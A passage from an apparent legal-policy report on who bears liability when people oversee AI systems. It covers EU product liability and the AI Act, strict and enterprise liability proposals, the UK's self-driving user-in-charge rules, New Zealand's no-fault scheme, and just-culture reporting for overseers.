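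There is a good argument that a breach of Article 14 of the AI Act creates a presumption of defect. Article 14 is a binding design requirement for high-risk systems, and its stated aims include protecting health and safety. Recital 46 of the Product Liability Directive also gives the example of a product without the means to log its operation that EU or national law requires. Article 12 of the AI Act requires such logging. If a breach of Article 12 creates the presumption, it is hard to see why a breach of Article 14 would not.

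But a breach of Article 14 may be as hard to prove as a defect, because the article is so general that experts can disagree about which oversight measures suit a busy ward. The patient would have a fairly clear case if the software gave the nurse no way to reject a dose, and a weaker one if the nurse could reject doses but the screen was confusing.

The presumption also concerns the product, not how the hospital runs its wards. If the provider designed a good review screen and the hospital gave each nurse three times as many patients as it should have, the hospital may have breached its own duties as deployer under Article 26, but that would not make the software non-compliant. So if a patient is physically injured, a breach of Article 14 in the software's design should trigger the presumption, but poor staffing should not.

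The timetable also leaves a gap of more than a year and a half. Dosing software is likely to count as a medical device, in which case Article 14 will not apply to it until August 2028. Until then, the patient would have to rely on other requirements, such as the existing medical-device rules on reducing the risk of user error.

### Other help with proof

The patient has other ways to establish a defect. If they present a plausible case, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its tests of how often nurses noticed errors. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

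A court must also presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage, which makes it harder for a provider to blame the nurse. Suppose the software had recommended 100 times the normal dose. The provider could say that any competent nurse would have noticed, but the more obvious the error was, the more it looks like an obvious malfunction. The provider would need another explanation for the strange output, such as a typing error by hospital staff.

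When a case is too complex for the patient to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, they may need to show only that the point they can't prove is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The difficulty must be "excessive", but Finland and Sweden left that word out of their proposals, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), so claims may be easier there. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on these presumptions.

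### The provider's remaining defences

Article 11 lists several defences, but few of them help a provider that relied on an overseer. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably appeared only after the product went on sale. This defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still under the manufacturer's control. The provider of a cloud-based dosing system can usually update it at any time, so it can rarely use this defence.

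A provider is also not liable if complying with the law made the product defective. This exemption would not cover a provider that added a review step because the AI Act requires one, since the review step didn't cause the software to use an old blood test. Complying with Article 14 is evidence that the product was safe, but not proof.

Most countries also let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence might work for an unusual fault in the AI model, but it would not work for the risk that nurses trust the software too much, which researchers have documented for decades. Finland's draft law does not include the defence, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

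A company that supplied only a component can also avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the product that uses it. If the dosing company built its product on another firm's language model, that firm would have to show that the design of the dosing product caused the defect, for example because the dosing company fed the model old test results.

### How the bill can come back to the hospital

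After compensating the patient, the provider can seek contributions from others who share liability. Article 14 of the directive gives it this right against other manufacturers and suppliers who are also liable under it. That doesn't cover a hospital that only uses the software, but Article 13 leaves national rules on contribution in place. If the hospital is also liable to the patient under national law, and a court assigns 40% of the responsibility to its understaffed ward, the provider could recover €80,000 of the €200,000 it paid.

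In a country where victims can sue employees directly, the provider might also seek a contribution from the nurse. It has little reason to when the hospital has far more money, but the possibility alone could worry a nurse who doesn't know how much of the bill the hospital would have to pay.

Contracts can shift more of the cost to the hospital. Under Article 15, neither a contract term nor national law can limit the provider's liability to the patient, so a notice that "the clinician is solely responsible for the dose" does not affect the patient's claim. But the article protects only the injured person. The provider can ask the hospital to promise in the purchase contract that staff will verify every dose and that the hospital will reimburse the provider if they don't. National contract law may limit such a term, particularly if it is hidden in standard conditions. A hospital that accepts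 the term takes on a cost that depends on how well its nurses check, and it should ask the provider for evidence that such checking is possible.

A hospital can also become a manufacturer. Suppose its IT department removes a feature that stops staff from approving a dose until they have entered the latest kidney result. If this counts as a substantial modification outside the provider's control and the hospital puts the changed system into service, the patient can claim from the hospital under the directive. The provider could then argue that the system was safe when it left the provider's control.

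### Losses outside the directive

Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. Property used exclusively for work does not count, nor does data used for work. If the damage qualifies, compensation includes the financial losses that follow from it, such as the patient's lost wages. According to Recital 24, purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves.

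| Who is harmed | Loss | Claim under the directive? | Effect of the overseer's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient given a dose the nurse should have rejected | Hearing damage | Yes, if the software was defective | None |
| Worker who failed to stop a robot | Broken shoulder | Yes, if the robot was defective | Can reduce or remove the claim |
| Applicant whose benefit an officer wrongly stopped | Missing income and bank charges | No | None, since there is no claim |
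| The same applicant | Medically recognised depression | Possibly | None, if the claim succeeds |
| Job candidate rejected because of a biased ranking | Lost salary | No | None, since there is no claim |

It is doubtful whether the benefits applicant could get compensation for depression. The directive covers this kind of damage, but the applicant would also have to show that the fraud software lacked the safety the public can expect, and courts are used to applying that test to products that cause physical injuries, such as burns or poisoning. Even a successful claim would not cover the missing benefit, because the depression did not cause that loss.

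The patient must also bring a claim within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Whether providers still gain from having someone to blame

For physical injuries, the directive gives providers a stronger reason to design oversight that works. Suppose a company's dosing software makes 100 dangerous recommendations a year and nurses catch 50 of them. Each one they miss causes €200,000 of harm. A clearer screen costing €3 million a year would help nurses catch 80, preventing €6 million of harm. If the provider has to pay for all the harm, the new screen is worth the cost. If courts let the provider pass two-thirds of the blame to nurses, the new screen saves it only €2 million, so keeping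 the old one is cheaper.

This depends on patients making claims. If only one injured patient in four claims, the screen saves the provider €1.5 million, and again isn't worth the cost. Many patients will never learn that software recommended their dose, let alone that it used the wrong blood test. The disclosure rules help only after someone has started a case.

Contracts can also weaken the provider's incentive. If hospitals agree to reimburse two-thirds of the compensation, the provider is back to saving €2 million. The hospitals would save the other €4 million, so together they have good reason to pay for the screen. But if there are 200 of them, each saves only €20,000 a year on average, and none can redesign the software alone, so they may instead tell their nurses to be more careful.

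The provider still has a reason to describe the overseer as careful and well informed, because this supports its argument that the whole arrangement was safe. This description does less harm than blaming the nurse afterwards if the provider has to support it with tests, but more harm if courts accept the manual as evidence of what nurses actually do.

The directive changes very little in the benefits office. When an officer upholds a false flag and the applicant loses only money, the software company owes nothing under the directive, however badly it designed the review screen. The company has as much reason as before to write in the manual that the officer makes the final decision.

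## Proposals to make the organisation pay without proof of fault

The benefits applicant can't claim lost income from the software company, and usually gets damages from the agency only if someone there was at fault. Several proposals would remove the need to prove fault. They rely on enterprise liability, which places the cost of harm on the organisation that runs the activity. Unlike ordinary vicarious liability, this would make the organisation pay even if its staff had been careful.

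### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

The economic case owes most to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to charge each accident to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it for the least money. That party will then prevent accidents when doing so costs less than paying for them, and courts don't have to decide how much care was reasonable.

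The last person who handled the file is often not the cheapest cost avoider. Officers could catch the false flags caused by mismatched addresses by comparing the addresses by hand. At five minutes per flag, checking 10,000 flags a year would take 833 hours and cost about €33,000 at €40 an hour. The software company could correct the matching once for €10,000, so it is the cheapest cost avoider. If false flags get through because officers have only two minutes per file, the cheapest cost avoider is the agency, since nobody else can change the schedule.

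An officer who has enough time and a warning about the addresses could prevent the error just by opening the file, so under Calabresi's principle alone the officer would bear the loss. One argument for charging the agency anyway is that it can insure itself and can see patterns that an officer can't. The number of false flags one officer misses in a year depends heavily on luck, but an agency with 100 officers who each miss two on average will usually miss between about 170 and 230, which is steady enough to budget for. Someone at the agency can also notice if a third of those involve people who have recently moved.

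Paying for harm also gives the agency a reason to pay for better checks. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 flags are false, each false flag that an officer upholds costs the applicant €2,000, and proper checks would catch 80% of them. The checks would prevent €480,000 of harm and, as before, cost €120,000 in extra staff time. If applicants have to prove fault and only one in ten succeeds, the checks save the agency €48,000 in compensation, so it has no financial reason to pay for them. If it must pay without proof of fault and half of the applicants claim, the checks save it €240,000.

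In this example, strict liability works only if at least a quarter of the applicants claim compensation and the money comes out of the budget of the managers who set the schedule.

### What an employee cannot pay

A nurse with savings of €20,000 can lose no more than that, whether the injury they cause costs €200,000 or €2 million, and the patient isn't compensated for the rest. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem, in which people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little financial reason to avoid it. Small companies can be in the same position, so strict liability often comes with compulsory insurance.

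Overseers might take less care if they don't have to pay for harm from the errors they miss. But their employer can still supervise them, retrain them, reward them for catching errors planted as tests, or dismiss them, and it has more reason to do so if it has to pay for that harm.

Workplace injuries offer some evidence on whether this is enough. In the early twentieth century, American states replaced most negligence suits by injured workers with workers' compensation, under which employers pay set benefits without proof of fault. James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery fell after the change, but Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose, possibly because supervisors could not easily watch miners underground. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi later estimated that the rate of fatal injuries at work would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation.

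Reading files is hard to observe, which makes it more like mining than factory work. The comparison is imperfect, since the miners were also the people who got hurt. But it suggests that making the agency pay will do less good if the agency cannot measure whether its officers check.

### Three European proposals

In October 2020 the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI (European Parliament, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, 2020). In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed the AI Liability Directive, which kept fault as the basis of liability. Bertolini argued for a return to strict liability in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), written at the request of the Parliament's legal affairs committee.

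| | Parliament's draft, 2020 | AI Liability Directive, 2022 | Bertolini's proposal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Operators, who control the system's risks and benefit from it | Whoever is at fault under national law | A single operator, who can then recover money from others |
| Proof of fault | Unnecessary for listed high-risk systems | Necessary | Unnecessary for high-risk systems |
| Harm | Death, injury, property damage and serious immaterial harm that causes economic loss | Whatever national law covers | No restriction to certain kinds of harm |
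| Maximum | €2 million for death or injury, €1 million for other harm | Set by national law | None |
| Main defence | Force majeure | No fault, or no causal link | Force majeure, perhaps also a reckless victim |
| The overseer | Possibly liable for gross negligence or intent | Liable as before | The victim has no need to sue them |

Force majeure means an extraordinary event outside the operator's control. Under the draft of the European Parliament (2020), the operator of a listed system could not escape liability by showing that it had taken care, so a hospital could not have avoided liability by blaming an inattentive nurse. Operators would also have had to take out insurance. The limits on compensation applied to the combined total for everyone harmed by the same operation of a system. If a self-driving bus injured five people who each lost €1 million, they would have received only €400,000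 each.

The draft only partly protected overseers from liability. One recital suggests that someone who uses a system without being its operator might be liable for gross negligence or intent, which implies that they would not be liable for ordinary carelessness. But a recital only guides interpretation, and would not by itself have stopped a patient from suing a careless nurse under national law.

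The fraud system might not have been on the Parliament's high-risk list, because the draft defined high risk in terms of autonomous operation. For unlisted systems, courts would have presumed that the operator was at fault unless it proved otherwise. An operator could have supported its case by showing that it "actually and regularly monitored" the system and reported irregularities to the manufacturer. The agency could therefore have cited its officers' checks in its defence, although a court could have relied on the word "actually" to reject rubber-stamping.

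The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and created a rebuttable presumption of causality, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page explains. If a victim proved that a deployer had broken a relevant duty, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. But a recital in the Commission's proposal excluded cases in which the AI only advised a human decision-maker, on the ground that AI does not make causation harder to prove in those cases. The presumption would probably not have helped the benefits applicant, because an officer had upheld the flag. An organisation could therefore have made claims against it harder to prove by adding a reviewer.

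The Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. On 3 December 2025 the legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* (2025).

Bertolini wants a single party to pay first because it is often impossible to tell whether a human slip, a software fault or poor maintenance caused the harm. Making all the possible culprits jointly liable would not solve this, since the victim would still have to show which of them were liable. If they were all liable without such proof, each would have to insure against the same accident. A single operator that had paid many similar claims could also afford to prove a design fault in court, whereas doing so might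 cost one victim more than the claim was worth.

Yet Bertolini defends strict liability as a way to compensate people, not to make AI safer. Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability has increased investment in safety, and gives more credit to safety regulation and reputation. If the same is true of enterprise liability, the calculation for the benefits agency is too optimistic. Research on workers' compensation gives some reason to think enterprise liability is different, at least where an employer's insurance premium rises with its accident record.

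### Hospitals, doctors and software companies

Many American doctors are not employees of the hospitals they work in, so the hospital doesn't automatically pay for their mistakes. In 1994 the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed that hospitals should take over this liability and that patients should no longer sue the doctors. Patients would still have had to prove negligence.

*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) addresses the further problem that doctors and hospitals have separate but connected duties when they use AI, with no principled way to divide responsibility between them. A common enterprise theory treats the parties as partners in one undertaking, so the patient doesn't have to show which of them failed. But a doctor who counts as a partner may have to pay part of the damages, and would be free of liability only under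 a rule that makes the hospital liable instead.

Making hospitals responsible has its own problems. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that a doctor could use guidelines addressed to health care organisations to reduce or avoid liability, while hospitals that can't meet onerous guidelines are in a difficult position. Courts may take a hospital's limited resources into account. It also makes little sense for thousands of organisations to evaluate the same system separately when one authoritative evaluation could replace much of that work. In Calabresi's terms, a single hospital is probably not the cheapest cost avoider when every buyer's copy has the same fault.

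A hospital can use its licensing contract to pass some of the cost back to the developer. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, recommends this, according to Stanford HAI, and also recommends negotiating terms that override disclaimers shifting liability to users. A small clinic has much less bargaining power than a large hospital group.

*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) shows that strict liability, negligence or no liability can each be the best rule, depending on what the available records reveal. Chan also points out that AI developers can design the record on which their own liability will depend. For instance, a dosing system might log "reviewed by nurse" after every click. Under strict liability, this log would not help the hospital defend against the patient's claim, but the developer could still use it in a dispute with the hospital over who pays.

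Strict liability only for injuries involving AI could discourage hospitals from using AI that makes patients safer. Suppose staff working without AI cause 200 injuries a year and a quarter of the injured patients prove negligence, so the hospital pays for 50. If AI reduced injuries to 60 but the hospital had to pay for all of them, it would save money by not using AI. Using AI would save money if the hospital had to pay for every injury, whether or not AI was involved.

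### Dogs, wolves and AI agents

With AI agents, it may not be clear which organisation should pay. Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph at Harvard propose sorting agents by how dangerous they are and whether someone is responsible for them, much as medieval English law distinguished dogs from foxes and wolves. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock classes an airline's chatbot as a Pomeranian, which does little harm and has an obvious owner to sue. A system that prioritises emergency patients is a pit bull, for which hospitals can be liable, according to Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026). Agents classed as foxes or wolves have no owner. Wolves are also dangerous, as when an uncontrolled agent empties someone's crypto wallet.

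Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away AI agents without a digital "collar" identifying their owner, and that the law might eventually let people sue an AI itself. Like an employee who can't pay, an AI couldn't compensate anyone unless someone had to provide it with money or insurance. The framework is easier to apply to systems with owners, and a benefits agency is plainly responsible for its decision to use the fraud software. But identifying the owner doesn't settle whether the employee overseeing the software must pay too.

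*Acting with AI* (2026) instead sorts cases by how the person and the AI worked together. When someone uses AI only as a tool, the ordinary rules on product defects and warnings apply. When the person and the AI plan together, the paper borrows the test for independent contractors, which depends on control. That test might put liability back on a worker who appears to direct an agent but has little influence over it.

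Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that a company should be as liable for its AI as it is for its human staff. Otherwise, employers would gain by replacing people with software, because they would no longer be liable for mistakes. Schneier cites a June 2026 German ruling that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Equal treatment would not penalise a hospital for switching to safer AI, but where a hospital is liable for its staff only if they were negligent, a patient would still have to prove something similar about the AI.

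### A driver who may look away

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further in releasing an individual from blame. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is not criminally liable for how it drives. According to the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the user must stay awake, sober and in the seat, but may watch a built-in screen. A company or individual known as the authorised self-driving entity takes responsibility for how the car drives.

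If the car needs the user to take over, it must issue a clear demand and allow enough time. The Act doesn't specify a number of seconds, but international rules for automated lane keeping require at least ten. If the car has already created a danger when the user takes over, the user keeps the immunity by driving as well as a careful and competent driver would. A user who ignores the demand becomes responsible once the time runs out, except for an offence that results from the car failing to deal safely with the lack of a response.

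The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls, a car that the user leaves badly parked, or self-driving outside the authorised conditions when the user has tampered with the equipment or knows that someone else has. To claim the immunity, the user must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The Act creates an offence of using a self-driving car in an obviously dangerous state, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies.

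Victims claim from the car's insurer under a separate 2018 law. The insurer pays and can then recover the money from others, such as the manufacturer. This is close to the single point of contact that Bertolini recommends.

The immunity is not yet in use. Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026), and restrictions on marketing ordinary driver assistance as self-driving start on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). CMS expects full implementation, including the authorisation of cars, in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

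Britain therefore has no data on whether the immunity affects safety. In the United States, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers, and found that the driverless cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly's transport committee is unconvinced that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's complex roads.

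The Act is a poor model for rules about most overseers, because it releases the user from blame by removing the duty to watch. A car passes the self-driving test only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, whose job was to monitor a test car. A benefits agency could still adapt the rule on handovers, holding an officer responsible for a flag only after giving them the reasons for it and enough time to check them.

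The UK government has also asked how many driverless cars one person should be allowed to assist from a control room, which amounts to asking about a caseload cap.

### New Zealand's accident fund

New Zealand has largely replaced lawsuits over accidental injury with a public scheme. Since 1974 it has paid for treatment and part of the lost earnings, usually 80%, whoever caused the accident. Levies on employers, earners and vehicle owners fund it, together with taxes. In return, injured people can't sue for ordinary compensation, although they can still seek exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct. Since 2005, patients injured by treatment have not had to show that anyone made a medical error. A patient who lost their hearing after an overdose could therefore claim, whether the nurse or the software was at fault.

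New Zealand's no-fault compensation scheme for medical injuries is cheap to run. Marie Bismark and Ron Paterson reported in 2006 that administration took about 10% of its spending, compared with 50–60% in malpractice systems elsewhere. But the scheme may weaken deterrence, since a careless hospital that pays the same levy as a careful one saves nothing by improving.

The evidence is mixed on whether limiting lawsuits leads to more harm. A study of 1998 hospital admissions in New Zealand found that about 13% involved harm from care. This was broadly similar to rates in countries where patients could sue, but such studies are hard to compare. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that limits on lawsuits in American no-fault states raised traffic deaths by about 10%. Paul Heaton and Eric Helland later found no such increase.

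A fund for AI could charge higher levies to organisations with worse records, but it would need data on claims. The European Parliament acknowledged in 2020 that insurers lacked such data. It rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance, but encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as an accident whose costs far exceed the maximum compensation. A fund like New Zealand's would not help the benefits applicant, because it covers injuries, not income lost through an official's mistake.

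### Dismissal, prosecution and reputation

The three European proposals concerned compensation and would not have changed criminal law. Making hospitals liable for their doctors would not change it either. New Zealand's experience suggests that this leaves individuals exposed to punishment. In the 1980s and 1990s, prosecutors there charged several health professionals with manslaughter over ordinary negligence, until legislators raised the threshold in 1997. Patients who can't sue can also complain to an independent commissioner, and a complaint can lead to disciplinary proceedings.

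Enterprise liability can protect a doctor's reputation. American insurers and hospitals must report malpractice payments made on behalf of a named doctor to a national database. If a hospital settles a claim in its own name alone, the payment does not go on the doctor's record. This protects a doctor who was in a moral crumple zone, but it can also hide a careless doctor's history from the next employer.

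An organisation that pays for every error has a stronger reason to find out who made each one. This is useful if an agency discovers that its officers need more time, but the agency can also dismiss one officer and leave the schedule unchanged, or give the files to freelancers who must reimburse it for any errors under their contracts. Legislators could ban such contract terms and allow recourse against employees and freelancers only for intentional harm. It would be much harder to stop an agency from dismissing an officer over a missed flag, or a newspaper from printing the officer's name.

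## Just culture and non-punitive reporting for overseers

Airlines in the EU may not normally punish employees for mistakes they have reported. An airline can fix only the problems it knows about, and the people who notice problems are often those who would get into trouble for reporting them. Safety specialists call the principle behind this rule just culture. Under it, people can report honest mistakes without punishment, but gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable.

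### Telling an honest mistake from negligence

The psychologist James Reason popularized just culture in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He thought that punishing honest mistakes mostly teaches staff to hide them, but he rejected blanket immunity. If an airline forgave a mechanic who came to work drunk, the other mechanics would rightly think the system unfair.

Reason proposed a series of questions for sorting cases. Did the person mean to cause harm? Had they been drinking or taking drugs? Did they knowingly break a rule, and was that rule workable? If the answers don't settle the matter, managers should apply the substitution test, which Reason adopted from Neil Johnston. They ask whether a colleague with the same training and motivation could well have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, they should not blame the individual.

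A benefits officer who upholds a false flag after the two minutes the schedule allows would pass this test. An officer who had twenty minutes and a written warning about recent moves, but never opened the file, would probably fail. An agency that plants errors could actually run the test by giving a disguised copy of the file to ten colleagues with the same caseload. If six of them also uphold the flag, the mistake was a normal one. But if everyone in an office rubber-stamps flags, they will all pass the test. The agency would then have a good reason not to punish one officer, but it still shouldn't close the case.

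Sidney Dekker, a former pilot who studies accidents, doubts that anyone can find a clear line between error and negligence in the act itself. In *Just Culture* (2007), he argues that people draw the line after they know how badly things turned out, so it matters most who gets to draw it.

### The EU's aviation rules

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes just culture part of EU aviation law. It defines just culture as one in which front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

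Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, aircraft designers and some others must report events that may pose a significant risk to safety, normally within 72 hours. Other people can report voluntarily. Each airline must appoint someone to handle the reports independently, and other staff may see the names in them only if an investigation absolutely requires it. National databases never contain names. If the analysis reveals a risk, the airline must send the authorities its preliminary findings within 30 days of the report and, in principle, its final findings within three months. It must also fix the problem, check that the fix works and tell its staff what it has done. Manufacturers can ask for information about their own equipment.

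An employer may not use a report to disadvantage the person who wrote it or anyone mentioned in it. This also covers contractors, so a freelance reviewer under similar rules would be much better protected than one is now. Nobody may use the report against these people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. The state also may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches of the law that it knows about only from a report, although national criminal law takes precedence.

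These protections do not apply to wilful misconduct, or to a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. An officer who overlooks an address that most colleagues would have noticed fails the substitution test, but that mistake is much less serious than either of these.

An EU regulation requires airlines to consult staff representatives before writing their internal rules on just culture, and requires each member country to appoint a body to which staff can complain. Five years after the regulation entered into force, the European Commission found that it had led to more reports and more complete ones, but that organisations struggled to put just culture into practice.

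### Two ways to protect the person who reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

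The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it but has NASA run it, because the FAA expected pilots not to trust the agency that punishes them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, look for hazards and send alerts to organisations that can act on them. By April 2026 they had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports, so most of the work is reading reports that do not lead to an alert.

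The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule prohibits the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a further incentive to report: the FAA waives the penalty for people who have filed a report, even if it learns of the violation in another way. The violation must have been inadvertent, the pilot must have reported it within ten days, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

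Denmark has had a law on reporting in health care since 2004. Hospital staff sent in several thousand reports in the first year. By the mid-2010s the annual number had risen to well over 100,000, largely because Denmark had extended the duty to nursing homes, family doctors and pharmacies. According to Styrelsen for Patientsikkerhed's *Dansk Patientsikkerhedsdatabase Årsberetning 2020*, staff near the event deal with each report first, then remove the names and send it to the national patient safety authority, which looks for patterns.

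The protection is narrower than the American waiver. Styrelsen for Patientsikkerhed's *Korrekt håndtering af rapporterede utilsigtede hændelser* (2018), a letter to regions and municipalities, explains that employers, regulators and courts may not punish people because of their reports. But staff have no protection if a case starts some other way, such as with a patient's complaint.

This difference affects whether reporting is worthwhile. Suppose an employee notices their own honest mistake, and there is a one-in-five chance that someone will find out anyway. On a single scale of harm to the employee, being blamed counts as 10 and the effort of writing the report counts as 0.5.

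| Rule | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10.5 | 2 |
| Nobody may use the report, but other evidence counts (Denmark) | 2.5 | 2 |
| The report also cancels the penalty (ASRS) | 0.5 | 2 |

Under the Danish rule, a report no longer gets the employee into trouble, but a selfish employee would still stay silent, so the system has to rely on the legal duty to report and on concern for patients. Under the American rule, even a selfish pilot has a reason to report. The five-year condition makes it harder to be careless repeatedly and use reports to avoid punishment each time.

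A government can also withdraw legal protection to save money. In 2024 the Danish government proposed abolishing the duty to report and the protection that came with it. The nurses' organisation Dansk Sygeplejeråd objected that patients would suffer. *Årsberetning 2024* (2025), the annual report of the Danish patient safety organisation PS!, describes a "massive" fight to keep the reporting system, which the government had included in a plan to cut 1,000 state jobs. The database survived and is moving to the regions.

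### More reports, but not clearly fewer accidents

Protecting people who report can greatly increase reporting. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 15 reports from controllers in the year before a 2001 law protected them and 980 in the year after, according to its employee Peter Nørbjerg. An increase that large must mostly reflect controllers' greater willingness to report, rather than more dangerous skies.

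The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it depends on both how many mistakes officers make and what share they report. If officers make 100 mistakes and report 5% of them, the agency receives 5 reports. If they later make 60 mistakes and report half, it receives 30 reports, six times as many, even though mistakes have fallen by 40%. The agency can detect this improvement only if it also measures mistakes independently, for example by examining a random sample of files.

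NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented, but it credits the reports with contributing to specific changes, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. Pilots' reports also helped change the name of the "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", which makes it clearer that watching is a job. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning systems have improved too. In English hospitals, Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues found in 2015 that higher reporting rates were not associated with lower mortality. That is a weak test, because a high rate can reflect either openness or many mistakes.

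Recent research in health care mostly concerns how staff feel. In *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021. Staff in non-punitive workplaces generally reported less distress after an incident, but none of the studies followed people over time to see whether they reported more incidents. Most were one-time surveys, so less distressed staff may simply have described their employer more kindly. The same caution applies to *Changes in Nursing Practice Among Clinical Nurses*, which links just culture to fewer defensive changes in how nurses work.

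Many staff still expect blame. In the 2025 survey of England's National Health Service, 86% of respondents said their organisation encouraged them to report errors and near misses, but 41% did not agree that it would treat them fairly if they were involved in one, and about 39% did not agree that they received feedback on changes made after reports. The charity Patient Safety Learning notes that the answers on encouragement and fairness have barely changed in four years. In an American survey of 445 hospitals, 64% of respondents gave positive answers about fair treatment and learning after mistakes, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. A large minority of hospital staff are evidently still unconvinced after decades of talk about just culture, so a benefits agency that announces a no-blame policy should not expect its officers to believe it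 at once.

### What an overseer would report

| Report | Example in the benefits office | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The system flags someone because of an old address | The software company |
| Near miss | The officer is about to uphold the flag, then notices the new address | Whoever designs the review screen |
| Override | The officer clears the flag | The agency, which can check whether the officer was right |
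| Approval without time to check | The officer upholds 47 flags unread in one day | The manager who sets the target |

In the earlier example, an officer has 60 files a day and can check only about 13 of them properly, which leaves about 47 without a proper check. The officer would need to send only that one number each day, not 47 forms. The software should also record overrides automatically, so that paperwork doesn't discourage officers from making them.

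Unread approvals are probably the most useful thing to report, because nothing else in the agency's records reliably distinguishes a flag that an officer checked and upheld from one that nobody read. They are also what the agency will least want in writing, because a count of them is good evidence that its decisions were in effect automated, and Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions. This is a strong reason for an outside body to collect the reports, as NASA does for pilots. A data protection authority would be a poor choice because it can fine the agency. An ombudsman might be better.

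### What the AI Act covers

Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the authorities as well, generally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. If the EU's AI Office is solely responsible for supervising a system, the provider reports to that office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

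A serious incident is one that led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A fraud system that kept flagging people of one nationality could therefore cause a serious incident, while a single payment stopped because of an old address probably would not be one.

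Article 73 of the AI Act does not cover near misses. One of its aims is to detect risks early, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, but an incident is reportable only after someone has been harmed or wronged. The aviation regulation also covers events that could endanger someone if nobody corrects them. Under the AI Act's definition, the crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 would have had nothing to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, sees gaps even for larger events, arguing that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be.

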